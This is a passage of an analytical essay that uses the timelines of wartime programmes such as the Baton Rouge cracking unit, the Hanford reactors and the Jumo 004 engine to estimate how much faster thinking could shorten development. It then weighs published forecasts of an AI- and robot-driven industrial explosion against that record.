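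Late timing, high priority and low standards all favour the new products, while bombing and poverty count against the German ones. These effects do not cancel out neatly, and eight new technologies and three established designs are too few to separate them.

### What a fair sample would look like

A fair sample would start from a list that officials drew up before anyone knew the results. A historian could take every programme that held top priority at the end of 1942, grade each by how new its technology was, and follow all of them to August 1945. Programmes that never reached volume production would stay in the sample, recorded as not having reached it by that date.

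Priority ratings alone would make a poor list, because a sample of everything with the top rating, A-1, would include much of the war economy. Officials gave A-1 to so many contracts that it became what Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe as a "hunting license" for materials. In November 1941 the government had to split it into ten grades, and it later added higher ones. The War Production Board also identified "critical programs", and its report for 1944 has sections on how it chose them. That list would be shorter, but it covers goods the services were already buying, so it would leave out research that never led to an order.

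OSRD's records could fill part of that gap. Gross and Sampat collected all of the agency's contracts from the US National Archives, including those for work that came to nothing. There were more than 2,500, worth over $536 million. Their data are public in *Data and Code for: America, Jump-started* (2023). OSRD usually wrote contracts for short periods, such as six months, and extended them if the work was going well, so the date when renewals stopped would be a clue to when a project was abandoned.

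The contracts have four weaknesses as a sample:

- They record research, not production. Contractors promised to study a problem and report by a certain date, and the army and navy placed most of the production orders.
- Money is a poor measure of effort. The firms working on synthetic penicillin held token contracts with no funding, while the firms that succeeded with natural penicillin paid for their own research.
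- A contract is not a programme. The Radiation Laboratory worked on more than 100 radar systems, mostly with money that went to a single university.
- Coverage is partial. OSRD handed the atomic work to the army in May 1943, oil companies developed fluid cracking themselves, and the V-2 and Jumo 004 were German.

A researcher could make up for the lack of production figures by matching OSRD's projects to delivery records. *Statistical Review*, a compilation of US Army procurement data, lists monthly deliveries by item group from January 1942 to August 1945. Projects with no matching deliveries would include the failures missing from the tables above, but also research that was never meant to lead to a product.

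## How much of the delay was thinking and how much was building

Even a complete list of wartime programmes and their dates would not show how the time between the dates was spent. Junkers first ran the Jumo 004 in October 1940 and reached volume production in the last months of 1944. Faster thinking could have saved years if the engineers spent most of that time on design and calculation, but it would have saved far less if they spent most of it making test engines and refitting workshops.

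### Four kinds of delay

The time between a first working device and volume production can go on four kinds of activity:

- Thinking is design, calculation and diagnosis, which means working out why something failed. In June 1940, for example, M. W. Kellogg redesigned the Baton Rouge pilot plant in three days.
- Experiments are tests that take physical time, including the time needed to build whatever engineers want to test.
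- Construction is putting up plants, making tools, obtaining materials, training workers and running the process until it yields enough product.
- Waiting is time when the work could go ahead but nobody has approved it, paid for it or agreed who should do it.

When a builder is idle, the delay counts as thinking if drawings are missing and as construction if steel is.

### The critical path

Design and construction can overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the delay. Suppose a kettle maker needs 6 months to design a new machine, 8 months to make it, 10 months to put up a building and 2 months to install the machine. These steps add up to 26 months, but builders can start on the building at once, so the project takes 16 months: 6 for designing the machine, 8 for making it and 2 for installing it. The longest chain of dependent steps is called the critical path. The building is not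 on the critical path because it could finish four months late without delaying the project.

Now suppose the design takes no time. The machine would be ready after 8 months, but the building still takes 10, so the firm finishes in 12 months. Cutting six months of design saves only four months, because the firm now has to wait for the building.

Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, turned this reasoning into a method. They drew each job as an arrow between two numbered events, such as "drawings finished" and "machine delivered". If t(i) is the earliest time of event i and y(i,j) is the length of the job that links it to event j, then

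t(j) = the largest value of t(i) + y(i,j) over all the jobs that lead into j

Working backwards from the finishing date gives the latest time each event can happen without delaying the project. A job is critical if the time available for it equals the time it takes. Kelley and Walker counted the delivery of materials, plans or funds as a job, so waiting for them can be on the critical path.

The critical path method (CPM) was developed for the chemical company DuPont. According to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), the company's chief engineer, Granville Read, set up the group behind it in 1956. During the war, Read had been responsible for DuPont's work on the Hanford plutonium plant. Hanford's planners did not have the method, so the project's critical path has to be reconstructed from dates.

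In the first live test of critical-path scheduling, on a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10 percent of the jobs and 7 of the 156 deliveries controlled the finishing date. The company's ordinary schedulers had already listed the deliveries they thought were critical, and their list missed three of those seven. If people running a project can misjudge its critical path, a reconstruction made 80 years later from a handful of dates can only be rough, so the estimates below are wide ranges.

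### The Baton Rouge cracking unit

Standard Oil's pilot plant first cracked oil with powdered catalyst in December 1939, and the full-size unit started up on 25 May 1942, about 29 months later. Roughly 9 of those months passed before construction began, construction took 19 and a half, and testing the finished plant took less than one.

Reichle gives enough detail to divide up the first nine months. The engineers ran the pilot plant with its faulty pump for 53 days, built the test standpipe in about two weeks, and spent just over six weeks rebuilding the pilot plant and getting the powder to circulate properly. This physical work took nearly four months, which leaves about five for thinking. Some of those five months probably went on repairs, so a low estimate for thinking is three months. Waiting for approval added little to the delay, since the board approved the full-size plant within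 about two weeks of the successful standpipe test.

The share of the construction period spent on thinking is harder to judge. The designers were still incorporating pilot results while the builders worked, but nobody recorded how often the builders had to stop and wait for drawings. The low estimate assumes they never did, which makes thinking 3 of the 29 months, or about 10 percent. The high estimate assumes they lost a quarter of the construction period, about 5 months, for a total of 10 of the 29 months, or 35 percent.

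The company's next unit at Baton Rouge supports a figure nearer the low end. Designers were working on the first plant by March 1940, and it started 26 months later. They were working on the improved Model II by May 1941, and the first one at Baton Rouge started 25 months later. For most of that second period the engineers could learn from a running pilot plant, and in the last year from a full-size plant as well. If thinking had been the main delay, the second unit should have taken much less time. The comparison is imperfect because Model II was itself partly new and steel was scarce in 1942.

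Thinking's share looks far larger when measured in effort instead of calendar time. Creating the process took 5 million working hours, and Reichle counts only about 125,000 more for engineering this particular unit. *80 Years of FCC*, a history by Grace, the successor to one of the catalyst makers, says that more than 1,000 technical experts worked on the project. For 1,000 people, 5 million hours is about two and a half years each, but they worked at the same time, and many of them did so before the pilot plant first ran. Counting from October 1938, when the research group formed, adds 14 months. If all of those were thinking, the high estimate of thinking's share rises to about 55 percent.

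Grace's account also includes a job off the critical path. The catalyst maker got approval for a full-size plant on 18 December 1941 and produced its first commercial batch on 9 May 1942, when operators at Baton Rouge were already loading powder into the unit. But the first runs used a natural clay, and the unit switched to synthetic catalyst only in August. If the new plant was meant to supply synthetic catalyst, as seems likely, it could have been about three months late without delaying anything.

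### The Hanford reactors

Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago first ran on 2 December 1942, and Hanford had made enough plutonium for a bomb by mid-July 1945, about 31 months later. According to OSTI's *100 Area*, a US Department of Energy history of the site, DuPont released the basic design drawings for Hanford's first reactor on 4 October 1943, and builders could not start on the reactor itself until then. DuPont's engineers drove the first stakes six days later.

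The high estimate counts all ten months up to October 1943 as thinking. It adds a month for diagnosing the xenon that stopped the reactor after it started, and another for design changes during construction. Manhattan District (1946), the army's official construction history, lists these changes among the difficulties in the reactor areas. The total is 12 of 31 months, or about 40 percent.

The low estimate is much lower, because in those same ten months DuPont also had to choose and obtain the site, build a camp in a near-desert and recruit thousands of workers, so finished drawings would have been of little use in February 1943. Crews began work on the first reactor's water supply on 27 August, about six weeks before they could start on the reactor itself. If the project lost only those six weeks to thinking, thinking took up about 5 percent of the total time. The American Society of Civil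 Engineers' page *Hanford B Reactor* dates the start of construction to 7 June, although Hanford Site's *B Reactor* gives October, as OSTI does. If crews were ready for the reactor in June, thinking held them up for four months, or about 13 percent of the total.

The managers shortened the schedule by overlapping work wherever they could. Once the designers had settled how much heat each reactor would give off, engineers could size the pumps and basins without knowing the reactor's details. Buyers ordered structural and stainless steel as soon as the design was far enough along, then stored it until the builders needed it. According to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, DuPont and the government also didn't write their memorandum of agreement until September 1943, about nine months after an informal letter had started the work. Negotiations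 that might have taken months at the beginning therefore caused almost no delay.

The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge did not delay the basic design of the Hanford reactor either, because it started only in November 1943, a month after DuPont released the Hanford drawings.

Most of the remaining 19 to 29 months went on jobs that had to be done in sequence. Workers began assembling the first reactor in February 1944 and finished its base and shields by mid-May. They took another month to lay the graphite and two more to fit the pipes and wiring. Operators then had to load the uranium, leave it in the reactor, let it lose some of its radioactivity and send it through the separation plant. The reactor did not reach full power until February 1945.

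### The Jumo 004

The Jumo took about 48 months to go from its first run to volume production. Of these, 31 came before the Air Ministry's order of May 1943, 13 passed between the order and the engine being ready for the production line, and about 4 were spent increasing output to volume production.

Design and testing alternated throughout the 31 months, so the dates don't show how long each took. A 100-hour test takes just over four days if the engine runs without stopping, so most of the experimental time went on making engines to test. The Deutsches Museum notes that Junkers began series production of the 004A for this purpose in summer 1942. The high estimate of thinking time is 25 months, which leaves six for building and testing engines. The low estimate is eight months, which leaves 23.

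The 13 months after the order included retooling, which would have taken time even with a perfect engine, and work on a vibration that broke turbine blades in late 1943. Junkers' engineers first looked for faults in the metal. In December, Max Bentele worked out that the blades' natural frequency of vibration fell within the engine's running range. The fix was to taper the blades more, shorten them by a millimetre and run the engine about 3 percent slower, a tiny physical change that took a lot of thinking to find. The low estimate counts two of the 13 months as thinking. The high estimate counts eight, because it includes work on the fuel regulator and other faults. Total thinking time is therefore 10 of the 48 months in the low estimate and 33 in the high one, or about 20 and 70 percent.

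Waiting for decisions probably caused little of the delay, although Speer's rivalry with Milch may have deprived the jet fighter of some resources. The Future of Things' *Jet Engine Development in Germany*, a popular account, says that jet developers had generous official support from at least late 1939. It also argues that Hitler's orders to build the Messerschmitt 262 as a fighter-bomber made little difference, because the engines were not yet ready for series production.

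### What faster thinking would save

If thinking makes up a share c of the total time T, and engineers could do it s times as fast, the shortened time is

T' = T × (c/s + 1 − c)

The term c/s is the thinking time that remains, and 1 − c is the time for everything else, which does not change. Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when they speed up one part of it.

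When s = 100 and c = 0.4, c/s + (1 − c) is 0.004 + 0.6 = 0.604, so the project finishes 1.7 times as fast. When c = 0.7, it is 0.007 + 0.3 = 0.307, and the project finishes 3.3 times as fast.

| Share of thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, speeding it up further makes little difference to the total delay. The share of the delay spent on thinking matters far more, and it is also the number that can be estimated least precisely from the wartime dates.

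The next table applies the formula to the three cases with s = 100. One period ends with the start of one plant, another with enough plutonium for one bomb, and the third at half of peak output.

| Case | Actual months | Thinking, low | Thinking, high | Months at the low share | Months at the high share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton Rouge unit | 29 | 10% | 35% | 26 | 19 |
| Hanford reactors | 31 | 5% | 40% | 29 | 19 |
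| Jumo 004 | 48 | 20% | 70% | 38 | 15 |

The two values of c used in the worked examples are therefore the high estimates for Hanford and the Jumo. The gains of 1.7 and 3.3 times are close to the largest this method can produce with these dates, and the low estimates give gains of only 1.05 to 1.25 times.

Even the high figures may be too generous, because the formula assumes that no other job becomes critical when the thinking gets shorter. In the kettle example c is 6/16, or 0.375, and the formula predicts that instant design would cut the project to 10 months. It actually falls only to 12, because the building becomes critical. Kelley and colleagues found the same effect when they used a computer to shorten projects. Each time they shortened a critical job, others became critical too. A shortage of workers can also limit the pace. One of DuPont's projects needed 27 mechanics but had only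 8 available, and allowing for this lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent. At Hanford, where a fifth of the construction workers left each month, labour might have limited the pace even with perfect drawings.

### Objections to the division

The formula leaves experiments at their full length, but better thinking might make some of them unnecessary. If Junkers had calculated the natural frequency of its turbine blades before they failed, it could have skipped months of breaking them. Suppose thinking takes 40 percent of the time and experiments 30 percent, and better analysis halves the number of experiments. If thinking is 100 times faster (s = 100) and the other 30 percent of the time is unchanged, the total falls to 0.004 + 0.15 + 0.3, or 45 percent of the original, and the overall speedup rises from 1.7 to 2.2 times. The Jumo's dates don't show whether half is a fair guess.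 Some tests also have a minimum length, since showing that an engine can run for 100 hours takes 100 hours.

Building a plant involves thinking too. On the small plant that DuPont used to try out its scheduling method, one vessel was too big for the opening in the second floor. The planners decided to install it before putting on the roof, which cost nothing and meant the builders didn't have to leave a hole in the wall. In the $10 million project, the computed schedule was two months shorter than the official one at no extra cost, and cutting another two months would have added only 1 percent to direct costs. Kelley and Walker describe such projects as lasting several years, so four months might be a tenth of the total. That is a real but modest saving from planning alone, and DuPont did not run the project by the new schedule, so nobody tested whether the builders could have kept to it.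 Kelley and Walker thought the first two months might only reflect error or padding in the original estimate.

Money can also replace thinking. The Manhattan Project's managers built three processes at full scale because they could not tell which would work, and Standard Oil and its partners had some 30 cracking plants under way before the first had run. This spending saved months of choosing, so thinking delayed these programmes less than it would have delayed a peacetime one with a tight budget. Faster thinking would therefore have saved them more money than time. If chemists had known in 1942 how to make K-25's barrier, the plant might have run up to a year earlier, and some of the spending on its rivals would have been unnecessary.

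All three objections suggest that thinking could save more time or money than the formula allows. Failures that appear only at full scale suggest the opposite. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start Up* (Bankoff 2004), a letter from an engineer who worked on the project, explains that the physicists' calculations used the measured neutron absorption of every material in the reactor, but not of xenon, which formed only once the reactor was running. Bankoff credits Hood Worthington, the head of DuPont's design team, with saving the start-up, which depended on the reactor's spare fuel tubes.

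The pilot reactor had given no clear warning because its initial design output was only 1,000 kilowatts, compared with 250,000 for each Hanford reactor. To find the problem beforehand by experiment, DuPont would have needed a much more powerful pilot reactor, and even the small one had taken nine months to build and start.

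## What the wartime record implies for AI-directed production

A humanoid robot that could do factory work could also help build more humanoid robots. This might lead to what forecasters call an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots take over the making of machines, the number of human workers stops limiting output, and production grows at an accelerating rate. To estimate its speed, some forecasters use how fast wartime production of familiar products grew, some use learning curves from other industries, and one uses government tables of what each industry buys from the others. They do not use penicillin, the jet engine or the other technologies that were unfinished when wartime orders came.

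### Ten times the output from better-directed workers

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers. Each worker carries a camera and microphone, and the AI uses the recordings to advise individuals and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three rough factors to estimate the gain:

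- about 2 from bringing average workers up to the level of the best
- about 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms
- about 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI does their old ones

*The Industrial Explosion* rounds the product, 12, to 10. Its forum version adds that this could happen within a few years.

American aircraft plants offer some support for the first two factors. The weight of airframe delivered per employee rose 4.6-fold between January 1941 and May 1944, not far below the sixfold gain that the two factors together imply. But the plants also had new tools, new buildings and long runs of the same models, so better direction explains only part of the rise. The gain across all American industry was far smaller, with output rising 45 percent from 1941 to 1944 even though millions of unemployed people had found work. The third factor is doubtful because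 extra workers need machines, and machine tools were the aircraft plants' worst shortage until the end of 1942.

### One year per doubling

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the stock of robots and other machines could then double in about a year.

One estimate starts from what factories already produce. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that had gone into new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four.

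The second is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories instead of renting space in old ones would lengthen this to one or two years, and replacing expensive engineers and managers with AI would shorten it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and one of its appendices gives a more cautious figure of a few years.

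Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper, because the same effort would make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. They base this on experience curves (also called learning curves) in industries such as chemicals, energy and electronics. Their range can be compared with the wartime figures by converting it to a learning rate, which is 1 − 2^(−1/k) if cost halves after k doublings of output.

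| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | Wartime product with a similar rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 3 | 21% | Labour hours on American aircraft, by the simplest calculation |
| 5 | 13% | Labour hours on a British turbojet |
| 10 | 7% | Unit cost of 523 American munitions |
| 17 | 4% | The same munitions, after allowing for a time trend |

Wartime labour hours fit the slower half of the forecast range, but wartime costs fall well outside it. This difference greatly affects how long growth takes. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) take 5.4 years when the time per doubling halves after every third one, and ten years when it halves only after every tenth.

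Cost is the better guide to how many robots a factory's output can pay for, but the munitions figures may understate how far robot costs would fall. Munitions makers bought steel and aluminium at prices that depended little on how many shells they had made. In an automated economy, robots would also mine and smelt the metal, so its cost could fall too. But at least a third of the wartime savings came with time rather than with output, and a faster ramp-up would leave less time for them.

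The third stage relies on machines built at the scale of atoms, whose numbers might double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this estimate on how fast fruit flies and rats breed, and the wartime record contains no evidence for or against it.

### Wartime growth as a yardstick

Denain and Rivière, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, compare growth before and after a surge in demand. In their table, 2.8 means output multiplied by 2.8 each year. The last column here divides the second figure by the first.

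| Case | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World output of FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

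The paper concludes that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth multiple by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, leaving out rubber, which was higher, and drones, which were lower. It then applies this range to present trends. Output of four-legged robots, for example, has been doubling every 10 months, a yearly multiple of 2.3. A demand shock would raise that multiple to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months (the paper gives five to eight). For robotic arms, wheeled robots and flying drones, the paper expects a doubling every 10 to 16 months.

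Engineers already knew how to make fighters, tanks and shells. The method also needs a meaningful growth rate from before the shock, which a technology based on a new principle lacks. Dividing the 78-fold growth of American penicillin output in 1944 by the growth of a few laboratories' output in 1941 would give no useful information about factories.

Synthetic rubber is the partial exception. Chemists already knew how to make it, but American output was close to zero, so the government had to pay to build an industry almost from scratch. Output multiplied by 4.65 a year, doubling every five or six months. Yet Denain and Rivière also note that building the industry took four years, even with huge amounts of public money. Fluid cracking took about as long, at three and a half to four and a half years from decision to volume. The growth rate alone makes rubber look like the fastest of the six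 cases, but its customers had a long wait.

Production of FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer through an onboard camera, ramped up in another way. For the war in Ukraine, it started in artisan workshops, with no conventional factories, and passed 2 million a year. Much of this growth is not visible in the table, because its drone figures are worldwide.

A workshop that assembles drones by hand can probably change the next batch cheaply, since it has few special tools to replace. Mittelwerk accommodated thousands of design changes to the V-2 in a similar way, by fitting parts by hand, but this took a great deal of labour. Drones are therefore a better precedent than tanks for a product whose design is still changing. Whether hand assembly would suit humanoid robots is less clear, because their joints need precisely made gears.

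### Robots by 2030

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. They do not model AI direction, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. In their scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, and they estimate yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

| Product | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs things to go very well |
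|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Wartime growth rates alone would imply 10 to 30 million humanoids. The estimate is lower because it allows for the time needed to build factories and for a shortage of reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A humanoid needs about six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that reducer makers could increase output 10 to 30 times if demand surged.

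The design of the hand could change this estimate. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand. If other makers copied that, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. Such a change after factories had started tooling up would increase demand for the scarcest component. Something similar happened at Oak Ridge in 1943, when a new estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb led Groves to double the size of a plant already under construction.

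Three years is a reasonable allowance for taking a finished design from order to volume production. The wartime products of known type took 18 to 39 months. The B-29, a new combination of mostly familiar parts, took 43 months. If robot makers were still at the B-29's stage when demand surged, they would probably not reach volume production until mid-2031.

### Converting car factories

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimates potential robot production from the total weight of cars built each year. Manufacturers build about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms in all. If car factories could produce half that weight in robots, at about 80 kilograms each, they could make more than 800 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He suggests reaching that rate might take less than five years, citing the car companies that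 switched to making planes and tanks during the Second World War.

The wartime switch relied less on converting existing factories than this implies. Ford built its bombers and Chrysler its tanks in new plants, and refitting a car-engine factory saved little time over building a new one. Weight is also a poor measure of how hard something is to make. A commenter on Todd's article objects that a car is a simple machine with generous tolerances, while robots have many precise joints that need individual calibration, and expects the scale-up to take 20 years.

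Raising output from about 10,000 humanoids a year to a billion in five years would mean a 100,000-fold increase, whereas American military aircraft output rose 45-fold in the five years from 1939. Todd allows for a slower path, in which car factories prove unsuitable and output only doubles each year. Reaching a billion would then take 17 years.

He also guesses that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than history suggests. In the three wartime cases with usable dates, thinking a hundred times faster would have shortened the wait by at most a factor of 3.3, and perhaps hardly at all. To reach the upper part of his range, AI would also have to speed up construction, for example with robots working around the clock.

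### What the input-output tables assume

Binder calculates how fast the economy could expand if machines did all the work and all output went into making more machines. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017 rather than historical growth rates. These tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables list each industry's equipment and buildings. He finds that the economy would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half the output.

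According to the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery would have to grow from 1 percent of output to 17 percent in an economy expanding at full speed. Today's economy makes far too few machines for that, so the second part models the changeover, using energy supply as a measure of the economy's size. In that model, energy production takes about four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again. Wartime America had the same shortage of machines on a smaller scale, when it had aircraft factories but not the machine tools to fill them.

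Construction time slows this growth, and the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple model of how much. Suppose each unit of equipment makes *a* new units a year, and each new unit starts work after a delay of L years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a = 1 and no delay, the stock doubles every 8 months. A six-month delay lengthens the doubling time to 12 months, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 20. Longer delays slow growth considerably but do not stop it. In the full calculation, Binder allows six months for buildings and one month for equipment. An average new American aircraft plant took 18 months to produce its first acceptable plane. Binder halves construction times because builders add materials gradually, but halving 18 months still gives nine, which is longer than the six he allows for buildings.

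The third part also drops the assumption that factories keep using the methods of 2017. In 1947, American industry used far less machinery and far more workers per tonne of steel than in 2017. If robots made labour almost free, the older methods would be cheaper, and combined with other savings they could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

All these calculations assume production methods that already work. Binder considers this cautious because new inventions would only speed things up. That is true once suitable robots exist, but such robots would themselves be a new product. He argues that the hardware is ready and only the intelligence to control it is missing, because operators have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. This is plausible for many tasks, but a few remote-controlled arms in a laboratory don't show that factories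 could make millions of durable ones.

His answer to bottlenecks has a similar gap. He argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This works when the missing input is labour, but K-25 lacked a barrier that nobody knew how to make well enough, and extra workers helped only after chemists had found a usable one.

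### Unfinished designs

New technologies such as the Jumo 004 jet engine could spend years in development before anyone ordered them in quantity. A forecast of robot production has to include a similar period if it starts from today's robots, but not if it starts when a capable robot is ready for production. The length of that period would depend on how much of the remaining work is on software, which developers can copy to every robot at once, and how much is on hands, gears and batteries, which engineers have to build and test until they wear out.

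Some faults would appear only in full-scale use, as the xenon poisoning at Hanford and the V-2's break-ups in flight did. Proving that a robot joint can last 10,000 hours takes nearly 14 months of continuous running. Engineers can test a thousand joints at once or overload them to make them fail sooner, but overloading may cause different faults from ordinary wear.

However, manufacturers need not wait for a good product. The Luftwaffe accepted short-lived jet engines because its aircraft seldom lasted long anyway. Binder's series applies similar reasoning to machines in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years spends nearly all its life as a negligible part of the stock, so a cheaper one that wears out sooner is the better investment. Todd expects clumsy robots to be useful in warehouses, as do Denain and Rivière. Early robots could therefore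 reach useful numbers well before engineers had finished the design, provided that their faults were tolerable. A robot that damages the parts it assembles would not meet that condition, and neither did the early V-2.

### Learning more from each test

In an online discussion of his forecast, Davidson guessed that a superintelligent AI might learn ten times as much as people do from each experiment and each unit produced. He saw this as a one-off gain, after which costs would fall along the same curve as before.

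If an AI-run factory started with ten times the experience, the learning-curve formula would multiply its cost by 10^(−b). At a learning rate of 20 percent, b is 0.322 and the cost falls by 52 percent. At the 7 percent rate found for wartime munitions, it falls by only 21 percent. Ten times the experience equals 3.3 doublings of output at either rate, so the factory would start a little over three years ahead if output doubled yearly.

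The gain might be larger if AI made some tests unnecessary, as an early calculation of the Jumo's blade vibration could have done. Such savings would make the learning curve steeper, instead of just moving the factory along it. Davidson accepted that this was possible.

Better analysis still needs data. The V-2's engineers could not have obtained in-flight readings, however intelligent they were, before they had instruments to transmit them. Better engineers might have built the instruments sooner, but building and fitting them would still have taken time.

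### Factories, regulators and customers

One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots, because building factories and winning regulatory approval take time. The speaker gives the example of Waymo, whose self-driving taxis already work but will need years to replace most human taxi drivers.

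The sceptical forecast is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it allows for growth close to the best wartime rates, sustained for much longer. Going from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 to 100 million a year would take between 12 and 13 doublings. American military aircraft production doubled every eight months for only about three years. At that pace, humanoid production would take more than eight years to reach 100 million a year and almost 11 to reach a billion.

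Institutional delays are harder to judge from the war because governments removed so many of them. Washington lent money for refineries, exempted oil companies from antitrust law, and let DuPont start on Hanford about nine months before signing a full agreement. Customers were also unusually tolerant of defects. Todd notes that a self-driving car has to be safer than a human driver before the public accepts it, whereas the US Army sent the B-29 into combat with an engine that still caught fire.

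Binder argues that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it, since a country that allowed robots would become much richer than one that did not. This argument depends on at least one government moving quickly. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The wartime record has the same limitation, since it shows how fast factories grew after governments had decided to pay almost any price for output.
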